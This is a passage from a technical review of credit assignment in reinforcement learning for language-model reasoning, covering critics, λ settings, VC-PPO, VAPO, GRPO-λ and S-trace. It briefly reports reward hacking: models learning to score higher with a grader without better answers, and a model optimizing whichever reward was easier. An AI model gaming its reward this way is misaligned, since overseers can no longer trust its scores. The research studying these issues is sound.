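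Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the training examples and judged the final results, which could favor the rubric-trained model. A check found no such bias, and Gemini agreed with the annotators about 88% of the time for both models. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of a strong teacher model. Training also lasted only 200 steps, and a model trained for longer might learn to get higher marks from Gemini without giving better answers.

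Larger models also produce unsound solutions. On 32 problems where the outcome-trained model's correct answers had all been unsound, the annotators found flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, both released in 2025. The problems were chosen because they easily lead to flawed reasoning, and o4-mini's terse answers were hard to judge, so these rates are not typical.

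### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step rewards

A process reward model scores every reasoning step, so it could help with both noise and unsound steps. DeepSeek tried one in the 2024 work, using a version of GRPO with step scores. For R1-Zero it used only rules that checked the answer and the format. *DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons.

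A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. A learned step scorer also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the training process. DeepSeek found step scorers useful for ranking finished solutions or guiding a search, but in its large-scale training the benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

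*DeepSeek-R1* presents these as lessons from its own failures but says they don't prove the approach can't work. It gives no measurements for the process reward attempt in that discussion, so "inevitably" is a stronger claim than the published evidence supports. Mang and colleagues' results lend some support to the second reason. They tested a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on spotting correct answers with unsound reasoning, and it got an F1 score of 0.38 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.69 for their rubric model. This result covers only one process reward model and one task. Theorists have separately compared how much data step and outcome supervision need.

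DeepSeek's objection about reward hacking applies to using step scores as rewards. It applies less to a critic that only helps estimate credit for the outcome reward.

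## A learned critic with decaying credit: PPO on long reasoning

DeepSeek gave up the critic partly because a half-finished solution is a poor guide to the final score. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance kept the critic and looked for the reason it failed. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with ordinary PPO. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) The model's solutions soon became much shorter, and its accuracy on AIME problems fell at the same time.

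A program checked only the final answer and gave +1 or −1, so nothing in the reward favored short solutions. Yuan and colleagues therefore suspected the way credit was assigned. They traced the failure to starting the critic from a reward model and setting $\lambda$ to 0.95, two habits that PPO users had brought over from other tasks.

### A critic that underrates unfinished work

A reward model is trained to score only complete responses. Halfway through a solution it tends to give a low score because the text is incomplete, and the score rises as the solution fills out even if the chance of success hasn't changed. This is a problem when a reward model is used as the starting point for a critic, which seems a natural choice because both read a text and output one number.

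Each rise counts as a positive surprise. GAE credits a token with the surprises that follow it, and more of them follow an early token than a late one. Yuan and colleagues plotted credit against position and found that it was more inflated for earlier tokens. They concluded that training favored early tokens and so shortened the solutions.

The usual $\lambda$ of 0.95 comes from work on simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. When the only reward comes at the end, the critic's last prediction error is multiplied by $0.95^k$ in the credit given to a token $k$ places earlier. This factor is about 0.006 at 100 tokens and $5 \times 10^{-23}$ at 1,000.

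This decay would be harmless if the critic were accurate, because a good or bad step would change the critic's prediction right away and be credited or blamed for that change. However, PPO normally trains the critic on λ-returns with the same $\lambda$, so the final score barely enters the critic's targets for early prefixes either. The critic has to learn the value of an early prefix from its own predictions slightly further on. If it stored a separate number for each prefix, each round of updates would move information about the outcome back by about $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ tokens, so an 8,000-token solution would need about 400 rounds. A neural network can learn faster by generalizing from one prefix to another, but this also spreads its errors between prefixes.

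### Two repairs and what they bought

Their repaired method, VC-PPO ("value-calibrated"), pretrains the critic before the policy starts to change. The policy generates solutions with its parameters frozen, and the critic learns to predict each solution's final score. VC-PPO also sets $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets, so that every target is the actual outcome, but keeps $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy's credit to limit noise.

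The paper's summary reports that AIME scores rose from 5.6% to 49.0%, but those figures come from different token limits. Ordinary PPO scored 5.6% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, while VC-PPO scored 49.0% with 16,000. At 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9%, which is still a very large gain over PPO. GRPO scored 35.8% at the shorter limit and 38.9% at the longer one. VC-PPO and GRPO scored about the same on science questions and programming contests.

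Pretraining the critic for 100 steps worked better than 50 or 150. After the same amount of policy training, the three versions scored 30.1%, 20.6% and 25.1%, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining overfitted. With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, they also varied the policy's:

| Policy's λ | AIME accuracy, one attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
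| 1 | 29.4% |

So bootstrapping, which introduces bias, beat the unbiased setting by 12 points. They attribute this to noise, which policy gradients tolerate poorly, though a model can still learn to predict an average fairly well from noisy targets.

Another of their ablations is hard to interpret. The version "without decoupled GAE" should show how much training the critic on decayed targets hurts performance. Its scores match those of the $\lambda = 1$ policy on three of the four measures, including both AIME measures, and differ only on programming. If "without decoupling" meant $\lambda = 1$ for both policy and critic, the comparison measures the effect of noise in the policy's credit, not the effect of decayed targets. A follow-up from the same company provides the missing evidence.

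### Bias from the critic's later predictions

Yuan and colleagues justify using different $\lambda$s for the critic and the policy by arguing that "plugging in an arbitrary value function does not introduce additional bias". The earlier formula for the effect of the critic's errors shows when that is true.

Write $\varepsilon(h)$ for the critic's error at prefix $h$. An error $j$ tokens ahead enters one surprise with weight $\lambda^{j-1}$ and the next with weight $-\lambda^j$, which leaves $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{j-1}$. The average credit is therefore the advantage $A$ plus these errors:

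$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_t \mid h_t, y_t\big] = A(h_t, y_t) - \varepsilon(h_t) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{j-1} \varepsilon(h_{t+j}) \,\Big|\, h_t, y_t\Big].$$

The error at the current prefix is only a baseline. The last term can bias the gradient, because it depends on where the chosen token leads.

VC-PPO rewrites the credit as the λ-return minus $\hat V(h_t)$ and then correctly drops $\hat V(h_t)$ as a baseline. But the λ-return still contains the critic's predictions for later prefixes, and these don't drop out. An arbitrary value function therefore adds no bias only if $\lambda = 1$, or if its later errors are the same on average whichever token the model picks. It remains true that choosing a different $\lambda$ for the critic's targets adds no bias of its own, and it may well reduce the bias by making the critic more accurate.

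The formula also explains the shrinking solutions better than inflated early credit does, because inflation shared by every possible next token acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average update.

Suppose a critic underrates unfinished-looking text by 0.3 and rates finished-looking text correctly. Partway through a solution, the model is equally likely to write "Therefore" and wrap up, or "Wait" and spend several hundred more tokens checking. It succeeds 50% of the time if it wraps up and 60% if it checks, so the true advantages are −0.05 and +0.05. Both tokens get an extra 0.3 because the critic underrates the current prefix. At $\lambda = 0.95$, "Wait" loses about 0.3 of credit because hundreds of tokens of underrated text follow it. The average credits are +0.25 for "Therefore" and +0.05 for "Wait". Both are positive, as in the plots, but training shifts probability to the worse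 choice. At $\lambda = 1$ the credits are +0.25 and +0.35, which ranks the choices correctly.

The factor $1-\lambda$ limits the effect of the critic's errors less than its size suggests. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it is only 0.05, but the weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{j-1}$ add up to nearly 1 over a long text, so the harmful term is a weighted average of the critic's errors over the tokens that follow. If the critic misjudges a line of reasoning by the same amount for $d$ tokens, a share $1-\lambda^d$ of that error ends up in the credit. For 500 tokens, that share is nearly 100% at $\lambda = 0.95$ and about 5% at $\lambda = 0.9999$. Errors probably persist this long, since neighboring prefixes differ by only one token.

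A critic whose error is the same constant $c$ everywhere can still affect length, because the harmful term, $c(1-\lambda^{T-t})$, depends on how many tokens remain. Training favors ending soon if the critic underestimates value and continuing if it overestimates value. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this matters only for choices that could end the text within about the next 60 tokens.

### Tying λ to the length of the solution

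Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, published a month after VC-PPO, kept its two repairs and made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the solution:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

GAE's weights add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, so this choice keeps the look-ahead for credit at 5% of the solution's length. $\lambda$ is the customary 0.95 for a 400-token solution and 0.9975 for an 8,000-token solution.

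The full method scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, again with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61. DAPO, a refined form of GRPO, had reached 50%. Yue and colleagues removed each of seven changes in turn. Without critic pretraining, the score fell to 11%, with the same collapse as in ordinary PPO. Training the critic on decayed targets lowered the score to 33%, evidence of harm that the VC-PPO ablation may not have provided. Without the length-dependent $\lambda$, the score was 45%.

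The remaining four changes have little to do with the critic, and removing any one of them lowers the score by 5 to 14 points. One of them adds a term that trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions. VAPO's lead over DAPO therefore comes from both better credit assignment and other improvements, though VAPO still scored 54% without the imitation term.

Yue and colleagues motivate the formula by noting how little of the final reward reaches early tokens at a fixed $\lambda$. Under the formula, the weight of the final reward in the first token's credit is $(1 - 1/(\alpha l))^l \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$, which no longer depends on length. But at their setting of $\alpha = 0.05$, this weight is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths, so the first token still receives almost none of the final reward. The gain of 15 points must have come from something else, perhaps from averaging the critic's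 predictions over several hundred tokens instead of 20.

Making $\lambda$ depend on length can create a small bias against tokens that open up risky continuations, even when the critic is perfect. With a fixed $\lambda$ and a perfect critic, later surprises average out to zero. Here their weight depends on the final length, which is unknown until the text ends and may be related to success. Suppose the next surprise is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, and failures run longer, so that $\lambda$ is 0.8 after a success and 0.95 after a failure. The average contribution to the earlier token is then $0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.475 = -0.0375$.

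### Making the critic more accurate

The bias comes from the critic's errors, so making the critic more accurate can also reduce it. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, built a recipe one change at a time using a deliberately easy test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly 100% on them.

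Ordinary PPO at $\lambda = 1$ improved at first and then collapsed. The critic cannot bias the gradient at that setting, so critic bias didn't cause the collapse. PPO limits each update by the *ratio* of a token's new probability to its old one, which blocks tiny changes to the probabilities of rare tokens but allows large changes to those of common ones. Training became stable when Qi and colleagues limited the absolute change in probability instead, which suggests that a collapse under PPO isn't always caused by poor credit assignment.

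Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made training unstable again, this time because of the critic. Its output was unbounded, and it predicted success probabilities below 0 and above 1. Restricting the predictions to the range of the reward let training approach the maximum score. The bias formula suggests that this works because the harmful term is an average of the critic's errors, and no error can exceed 1 if the predictions stay between 0 and 1.

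They also found that a common check on critics can mislead. The check is *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the targets that the critic's predictions account for. With decayed targets, it quickly rose to nearly 1 while policy training was still unstable. Those targets consist largely of the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic can match them without predicting the outcome well. Training the critic on actual outcomes, as VC-PPO does, stabilized the rewards and made the check meaningful.

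Another way to improve the critic is to show it the answer. Venkatraman and colleagues found that this helped most on Sudoku. They point out that an ordinary critic has to partly solve the puzzle to judge whether a move is good, while a critic with the solved grid can check the move against it. They used $\lambda = 1$, but at lower values showing the critic the answer should reduce bias as well as noise.

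The benefit varies a lot between tasks. Qi and colleagues found that showing the critic the reference answer sped up training and raised scores on the 2025 AIME when they trained on 40,000 problems. With only 1,460 problems, scores rose faster but started to fall earlier, a sign of overfitting. On open-ended questions, showing the critic the grading rubric improved its predictions but didn't improve the model.

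Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, found a similar mismatch in mathematics. At the last token, a critic that saw the answer and a worked solution explained 97% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. Yet the models trained with the two critics differed by less than a percentage point. This may be because the critics' predictions were about equally good near the start of the solutions. Unlike a solved Sudoku grid, which can be used to check every move, knowing that the answer is 73 makes it easy to check the last line but helps little in judging whether an opening idea will work.

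A poor critic does the most damage early in training. Venkatraman and colleagues tried to limit this with TETHER, a baseline that mixes the average score of the group's other solutions with the critic's prediction. The mixture starts with no weight on the critic and shifts toward whichever combination best predicted outcomes in earlier batches. TETHER did better than the critic alone on all four tasks tested. Compared with the group average, it did better on two, equally well on one and slightly worse on Sudoku. The mixture ended up giving the critic the most weight on Sudoku, even though the ordinary critic had performed worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic eventually became good, but only after its early errors had harmed the policy's training.

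### How much bias is worth accepting

Wei and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of critics with GRPO: more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Their starting point is that a larger batch (more solutions per update) reduces noise but not bias. They describe a gradient estimate by two numbers. Its *alignment* $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average and the true gradient, so $c = 1$ means the estimate points the right way on average. Its *noise scale* $\nu$ is its variance divided by the squared length of that average. For a batch of $B$ solutions, the cosine one can expect is roughly

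$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Suppose a critic-based estimate has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 100$, and a group-based one has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$. With 16 solutions, their expected cosines are 0.33 and 0.20, so the critic-based estimate is much better despite its bias. With 4,096 solutions, they are 0.89 and 0.95, so the group-based estimate is better. The two are equally good at about 1,180 solutions.

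To test this, they computed a nearly exact gradient for a simulated running robot from about two million attempts. PPO's estimates were always less closely aligned with this gradient than GRPO's, but they were less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. The estimates that relied most on the critic lost the most alignment as training went on. These measurements are direct evidence of bootstrapping bias, though in a network with a few thousand parameters.

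The language models behaved much as the theory predicts. Wei and colleagues used VAPO's formula with $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, which gives the final reward a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51 at the first token. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model did best with a critic, by about 2 to 3 points, when each update used 4 or 16 solutions. With 4,096 solutions, the model scored about 48% with GRPO and with the two larger values of $\alpha$, but 46.9% with $\alpha = 0.1$. VAPO itself sets $\alpha$ to 0.05, which relies on the critic even more heavily than 0.1 does.

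A critic also takes computing time. But in training an agent to work in a command-line terminal, PPO with 128 attempts per update did as well as GRPO with 512, using about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours instead of 342). At 2,048 attempts, the two methods scored the same and GRPO used less computation. These results come from one training run per setting.

For tasks like these, where a model alternates between writing commands and reading the replies, Ren, Yang and colleagues apply the decay once per turn instead of once per token (*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). They noticed that their critic's predictions changed mostly between turns. In the median attempt, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation.

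Adding up the surprises within a turn cancels the critic's predictions inside it. The bias formula keeps the same form, but now includes only the critic's errors at the boundaries between turns. Ren and colleagues characterize the error of their turn-level credit in the same way. They also add a correction that distributes credit among the tokens of a turn without changing the turn's average.

On a web-research benchmark, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.1%, compared with 40.9% for PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. Some of this gain came from a separate change to how PPO limits its updates; without it, the model scored 45.7%. When every token in a turn received the same credit, the model scored 41.8%, so turn-level decay alone was only slightly better than ordinary PPO.

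These studies differ on whether $\lambda$ should be below 1 and, if so, by how much. The raw values are hard to compare because 0.8 per turn can decay credit more slowly than 0.99 per token. The table therefore also gives the weight of the final reward in the first token's credit, which is 1 when $\lambda = 1$.

| Study | Settings compared | Weight of the final reward at the first token | Result |
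|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | λ = 0.95, 0.99 and 1 | almost 0, almost 0, 1 | 41.3%, 41.9% and 29.4% on AIME |
| Qi and colleagues | λ = 0.99, α = 0.4, λ = 1 | almost 0, 0.08, 1 | 0.99 learned fastest but lost accuracy on new problems; 1 was slower; α = 0.4 was the best compromise |
| Wei and colleagues, batches of 4,096 | α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.00005, 0.14, 0.51 | 46.9%, 48.2% and 48.1% on mathematics |
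| Venkatraman and colleagues | λ = 0.999888 and 1 | 0.4, 1 | 0.999888 gave higher reward |
| Ren and colleagues | λ = 0.6, 0.8 and 0.85 per turn | 0.03, 0.2, 0.3 (for 8 turns) | 47.5%, 48.1% and 46.4% on web research |

Venkatraman and colleagues advise against low values of $\lambda$, but they got clearly better results with $\lambda = 0.999888$ than with $\lambda = 1$, both for their ordinary critic and for the one that saw the answer. They chose that value so that about 40% of the final reward would reach the first of 8,192 tokens. They ran only two seeds, on one set of puzzles. They argue that earlier studies missed this range by jumping from 1 to values that wipe out the final reward, and they cite DeepSeek-R1, which compared only 0.95 and 1.0 for long solutions.

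Wei and colleagues' results give less reason to expect a gain there. In their simulated control tasks, $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 of $\alpha = 1.5$, on a scale from 0 to 1, at every batch size. They didn't train a language model at $\lambda = 1$, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

Yuan and colleagues saw a 12-point loss at $\lambda = 1$ but succeeded at 0.95, where the first token's credit depends entirely on the critic. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the other studies. Their well-pretrained 32-billion-parameter critic may make smaller errors than the critics in those studies. Part of the loss may also come from PPO's usual limit on probability ratios rather than from noisy credit. Yuan and colleagues used that limit, and Qi and colleagues saw training collapse with it at $\lambda = 1$. Repeating the VC-PPO comparison with the other limit would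 show how much of the 12-point loss is due to $\lambda$.

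## Eligibility traces without a critic: GRPO-λ and S-trace

GRPO has no critic and so no λ. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) add a λ in *GRPO-λ*. Their method keeps a decaying trace of earlier tokens, as the backward view of GAE does, but multiplies the trace by GRPO's group score instead of a critic's prediction errors. They noticed no significant difference in training time. But the group score is the same at every step, so the trace can't separate good steps from bad ones as it could with errors that vary from step to step.

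### From a trace to a position weight

The backward view writes GAE's update as $\sum_t \delta_t e_t$, each surprise times the trace at that token. Parthasarathi and colleagues set every $\delta_t$ to $A$, the solution's normalized group score:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A\, e_t = A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j \le t} \lambda^{t-j} g_j = \sum_{j=1}^{T} A\, w_j\, g_j, \qquad w_j = \sum_{t=j}^{T} \lambda^{t-j} = \frac{1-\lambda^{T-j+1}}{1-\lambda}.$$

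So token $j$ gets GRPO's usual credit times a weight $w_j$ that depends only on how many tokens follow it. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the last token has weight 1, a token 100 places earlier has weight 64, and tokens far from the end have weights close to 100. The quality of a step affects its credit only through the final score, which all the tokens share.

In GAE the surprises add up to one outcome, which is divided among the tokens. In GRPO-λ every token carries the whole outcome, and an early token is credited with it again for each later token. Plain REINFORCE would produce the same credit if the reward were $A$ at every token instead of $A$ once, with later rewards discounted by $\lambda$. GRPO-λ therefore effectively changes the reward, even though it looks like a new estimator for the old one.

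A more literal translation of GAE would use the group average as a crude critic that predicts the same value at every prefix. The temporal-difference error would then be zero until the last token, where it is $R - \bar R$, so token $j$ would get $\lambda^{T-j}(R - \bar R)$. Late tokens would get the most credit, except at $\lambda = 1$, where all tokens get equal credit. In GRPO-λ, early tokens get the most credit, and credit is equal at $\lambda = 0$. Setting $\lambda = 0.99$ is therefore close to pure outcome credit in GAE, but far from GRPO in GRPO-λ.

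Parthasarathi and colleagues also tried two other weightings. The first, called "both", is meant to make early tokens count as much as recent ones in each trace. Summed over all positions, it gives the first token a weight equal to the length of the solution. The second skips the trace and multiplies the loss at position $t$ by $1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{t-1}$. They present it as a simplification of the trace, but it gives more weight to later tokens, which is the opposite of what the trace does.

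These are the weights in a 256-token solution at $\lambda = 0.99$:

| Method | First token | 100 places before the last | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GAE, group average as critic | 0.08 | 0.37 | 1 |
| GRPO-λ, trace | 92 | 64 | 1 |
| GRPO-λ, "both" trace | 256 | 64 | 1 |
| GRPO-λ, direct weight | 1 | 79 | 92 |

### When a weight only rescales

Multiplying credit by a position weight doesn't change which tokens training prefers at that position, provided the weight is set before the model picks the token. Let $q(y)$ be the chance of success after token $y$ at some prefix, and $b$ the group's average. With a weight $w$ that depends only on the prefix, the average credit of $y$ is $w\,(q(y) - b)$. The term with $b$ is a baseline and drops out, leaving the correct credit scaled by the same $w$ for every possible next token. Training therefore moves faster at some positions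 than at others. Since all positions share the model's parameters, the weights can still affect the outcome where improving one position makes another worse. The direct weight meets the condition because the token's position is known before the model picks it.

The trace's weight on a token depends on how many tokens follow it, which isn't known when the model chooses the token and may depend on that choice. Suppose that late in a solution the model can either finish in 20 tokens or check its work for 300. At $\lambda = 0.99$ the weights are about 18 and 95. If the group's success rate is 50%, a correct answer has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, ignoring the divisions by $s$ and by length.

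If the solution is going well and succeeds 60% of the time either way, wrapping up gets an average credit of $0.1 \times 18 = 1.8$ and checking gets 9.5. Training favors checking, though checking makes no difference to the result. If the solution is going badly, with a 30% chance of success after wrapping up and 35% after checking, the average credits are −3.6 for wrapping up and −14.3 for checking. Training favors wrapping up, though checking would help. More samples don't fix either error. The trace lengthens solutions that are doing better than the group and shortens those that are doing worse.

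The same effect appears in whole solutions. The average weight is 37 in a 100-token solution and 90 in a 1,000-token one, so a token in the long solution gets on average about 2.4 times as much credit for a correct answer or blame for a wrong one. GRPO's original division by length has the opposite effect. On its own, it gives tokens in the short solution ten times the credit or blame of tokens in the long one. With both in place, the ratio falls to about four.

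The weighting matters less in long solutions because it levels off after a few hundred tokens. In a 10,000-token solution, nearly every token has a weight close to 100, so GRPO-λ is almost GRPO with larger gradients. Parthasarathi and colleagues capped solutions at 256 tokens for most of their models, and the weight changes throughout solutions that short.

They justify weighting by position partly by claiming that GRPO's baseline, the average success rate from the bare prompt, becomes more biased for later tokens. The baseline proof shows that it adds noise there but no bias. They also claim that the value of a prefix can fall below the value of the prompt by at most the probability that the model would have finished by then. This bound holds for the average over prefixes but not for each one. In the earlier three-step example, the mistake at step 2 leaves the chance of success below the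 prompt's, even if no solution could have ended by then. When they added the bound to the credit as a correction, it made training worse.

### What GRPO-λ achieved

They trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, three based on Qwen and one on Llama, on each of four sets of mathematics problems, with groups of eight solutions. They report that training accuracy was 30–40% better than with GRPO. On five test benchmarks, averaged over the training sets, the gains were smaller:

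| Model | GRPO | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.4% | 34.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5% | 36.3% |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-3B | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.9% | 45.1% |

GRPO-λ highlights a 4.5-point gain for the 7-billion-parameter model, but this comes from the training set where the model did best. The result includes a ten-point gain on the 2024 AIME, where the model went from five correct answers to eight out of 30. The paper reports no repeated seeds or error bars.

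The direct weight is the most informative comparison, because it boosts late tokens where the trace boosts early ones. Parthasarathi and colleagues report that the two gave similar training accuracy and that all their weightings beat GRPO. The benchmark scores are less uniform. Averaged over the four training sets, they come to:

| Model | GRPO | Trace, λ = 0.98 | Trace, λ = 0.99 | Direct weight, λ = 0.98 | Direct weight, λ = 0.99 |
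|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.4% | 34.5% | 34.8% | 31.8% | 34.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5% | 35.9% | 36.7% | 30.1% | 36.2% |

At 0.99, the two opposite weightings score within about half a point of each other, and both beat GRPO. That would be hard to explain if the gain came from crediting the right tokens. At 0.98, the direct weight fell below GRPO, which could mean that neglecting early tokens hurts, or could be noise. Individual runs varied a lot. When the R1-Distill 1.5B model was trained on GSM8K, plain GRPO scored 40.5% and beat all eight variants.

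The variants share two other differences from GRPO. One is a clamp that replaces any credit below −0.1 with −0.1. Parthasarathi and colleagues added it because strong negative credit can damage a model's parameters, and they list it only in the settings for GRPO-λ. In the earlier group with two correct solutions out of eight, the clamp changes the credit for each wrong solution from −0.58 to −0.1 and leaves the credit for each correct one at +1.73, so training consists mostly of imitating the correct solutions.

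For 0-or-1 rewards and equal credit, a clamp is equivalent to changing the baseline and scale for each problem, so it doesn't reverse which responses training reinforces. But combined with the trace, it affects length. In that group of eight, the clamp makes the average credit positive wherever the chance of success exceeds about 5%. Almost every position is then treated as going well, which favors longer continuations.

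GRPO-λ's updates are also larger than GRPO's. Both kinds of weight multiply the reward's gradient by about 64 on average in a 256-token solution. The penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point keeps the same coefficient, so it is relatively much weaker. Parthasarathi and colleagues found that GRPO-λ moved the model further from its starting point, and they suggest that this may help learning. To show that credit assignment caused the gains, the experiments would need to give GRPO the same clamp and a weaker penalty.

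They also observed reward hacking. When they rewarded one of the models for format as well as accuracy, training could become unstable, and after many steps the model optimized whichever reward was easier. They dropped the format reward and instead taught the format beforehand with examples.

### S-trace: clipping and selection

In *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026) retested GRPO-λ without the clamp and found that it "does not outperform GRPO overall". (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training this report describes.) They attributed this result partly to how GRPO-λ interacts with clipping.

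PPO and GRPO use each batch for several updates, so they limit the ratio $u_j$ of token $j$'s new probability to its old one. Once $u_j$ has moved more than 20% in the direction that the credit pushes it, clipping cuts off the token's gradient. GRPO-λ applies the same limit to a product over the whole text so far:

$$U_t = \prod_{j \le t} u_j^{\lambda^{t-j}}.$$

Small changes can accumulate in this product. If every token becomes 0.5% more likely, no single ratio is near the limit, but at $\lambda = 0.99$ the product approaches 1.65 in a long text. Clipping then removes position $t$'s contribution to its own token and to every earlier one. Real ratios move in both directions and partly cancel, but Mou and colleagues measured more clipping in GRPO-λ than in GRPO throughout training.

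S-trace goes back to judging each position by its own ratio. If $\bar u_t$ is that ratio, set to zero when clipping applies, then with every token included the credit of token $j$ is

$$A \sum_{t=j}^{T} \lambda^{t-j}\, \bar u_t.$$

Each later token passes credit back in proportion to its own ratio. A token whose ratio has hit the limit can therefore still receive credit through later tokens. Mou and colleagues call this *successor reweighting*. It makes better use of each batch but weakens the limit on how far one token's probability can move.

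They prove that this estimate stays close to the trace estimate whose ratios belong to the earlier tokens. The gap is smaller when the policy has changed less and when $\lambda$ is lower, and it is zero before the first update on a batch. But that trace estimate also puts the same $A$ at every position, so it still has a length bias, and an estimate close to it may not be close to the true gradient.

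S-trace also restricts credit from later tokens to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, where the model was least sure what to write next. All tokens keep their ordinary credit. At $\lambda = 0.9$, which Mou and colleagues chose, a selected token has a weight of nearly 10 unless it is close to the end, and every other token has a weight of 1. Before clipping, S-trace is therefore roughly GRPO with ten times the credit on uncertain tokens.

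Favoring such tokens makes sense because a token the model was almost certain to write can have only a small advantage. Suppose the model writes a token with probability 0.99. The average chance of success at that point comes almost entirely from this token, so its advantage is only $0.01\,(q - q')$, where $q$ and $q'$ are the chances of success after this token and after the alternatives. That advantage can't exceed 0.01 in size, yet GRPO may assign the token +0.5 or −0.5, nearly all of which is noise. A token chosen with probability 0.5 could have an advantage of up to 0.5.

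Entropy is also a property of the prefix, known before the model picks a token. Choosing tokens by a fixed entropy threshold would therefore only rescale their credit, as the direct weight does. Taking the highest-entropy fifth of tokens in finished text lets later tokens influence the cutoff, though probably not by much. Entropy measures how open the choice of token was, not how much the outcome depends on it. A model may give similar probabilities to "so" and "thus", for example, when nothing depends on which it picks.

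Confident (low-entropy) parts of a solution can also provide useful signal. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2026) describes LESS, a method that compares low-entropy segments across solutions to the same problem. It strengthens segments that occur only in correct solutions, weakens those that occur only in wrong ones, and gives no credit to those found in both. LESS improved on GRPO across three models and six mathematics benchmarks. This can be consistent with the finding that one confident token deserves little credit, because a whole segment that appears only in correct solutions may result from a good decision made earlier.

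### S-trace's results

Mou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, capping solutions at 2,048 tokens for the smaller two and 3,072 for the largest. They scored the smaller two by pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over five benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Average pass@16 |
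|---|---|
| GSPO | 57.8% |
| GRPO | 58.5% |
| GRPO-λ, λ = 0.9 | 60.6% |
| S-trace, random tokens | 61.1% |
| GRPO-λ, λ = 0.99 | 63.8% |
| S-trace, high-entropy tokens | 64.7% |

(GSPO is a relative of GRPO that clips whole solutions instead of tokens. Mou and colleagues treat it as a trace without decay.)

S-trace beat GRPO by 6.2 points. Boosting a random fifth of the tokens beat GRPO by 2.6 points, so selecting tokens by entropy accounts for a little over half of S-trace's gain. The remaining 2.6 points must come from something that doesn't depend on which tokens get the boost, perhaps the different clipping or the larger updates. GRPO-λ at $\lambda = 0.99$, which doesn't select tokens, came within a point of S-trace.

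GRPO-λ clearly outperformed GRPO on this model but trailed it on the others, by about half a point at 1.7 billion parameters and by 1.4 points at 8 billion. These mixed results suggest that the clamp contributed to the steadier gains in the original work, but the evidence is inconclusive because the two studies also used different models, data and length limits.

On average, S-trace scored 1.8 points above GRPO on the smallest model and 2.6 points above it on the largest, but the gap on the largest varied widely by benchmark. There, S-trace scored 11 points below GRPO on the 2024 AIME, 15 above it on the 2025 AIME and 4 above it on BeyondAIME, a harder set. For the smaller models, Mou and colleagues report means over three runs. In the comparison of GSPO, GRPO-λ and S-trace on the 4-billion-parameter model, all three methods have a standard deviation of exactly zero on one benchmark. That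 would be odd if each run trained a separate model, so the runs may be repeated evaluations of one trained model per method.

When all tokens received credit from their successors, $\lambda = 0.9$ beat 0.8 and 0.7 on both AIME sets. But training was unstable at both 0.9, where the gradient norm reached 3.2, and 0.99, where it reached 27.8. That ninefold increase is close to the tenfold increase in the largest weight, as one would expect if the trace mainly scales the gradient. Selecting a fifth of the tokens reduced the norm to 2.5.

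### Shorter answers

S-trace produced the shortest solutions of the methods compared. GRPO-λ also shortened solutions faster than GRPO did, but GSPO, which has no decay, did not. Mou and colleagues suggest that noisy tokens collect towards the end of a solution, so emphasizing earlier tokens would sharpen the choices that shape the rest of the text and prevent noisy continuations.

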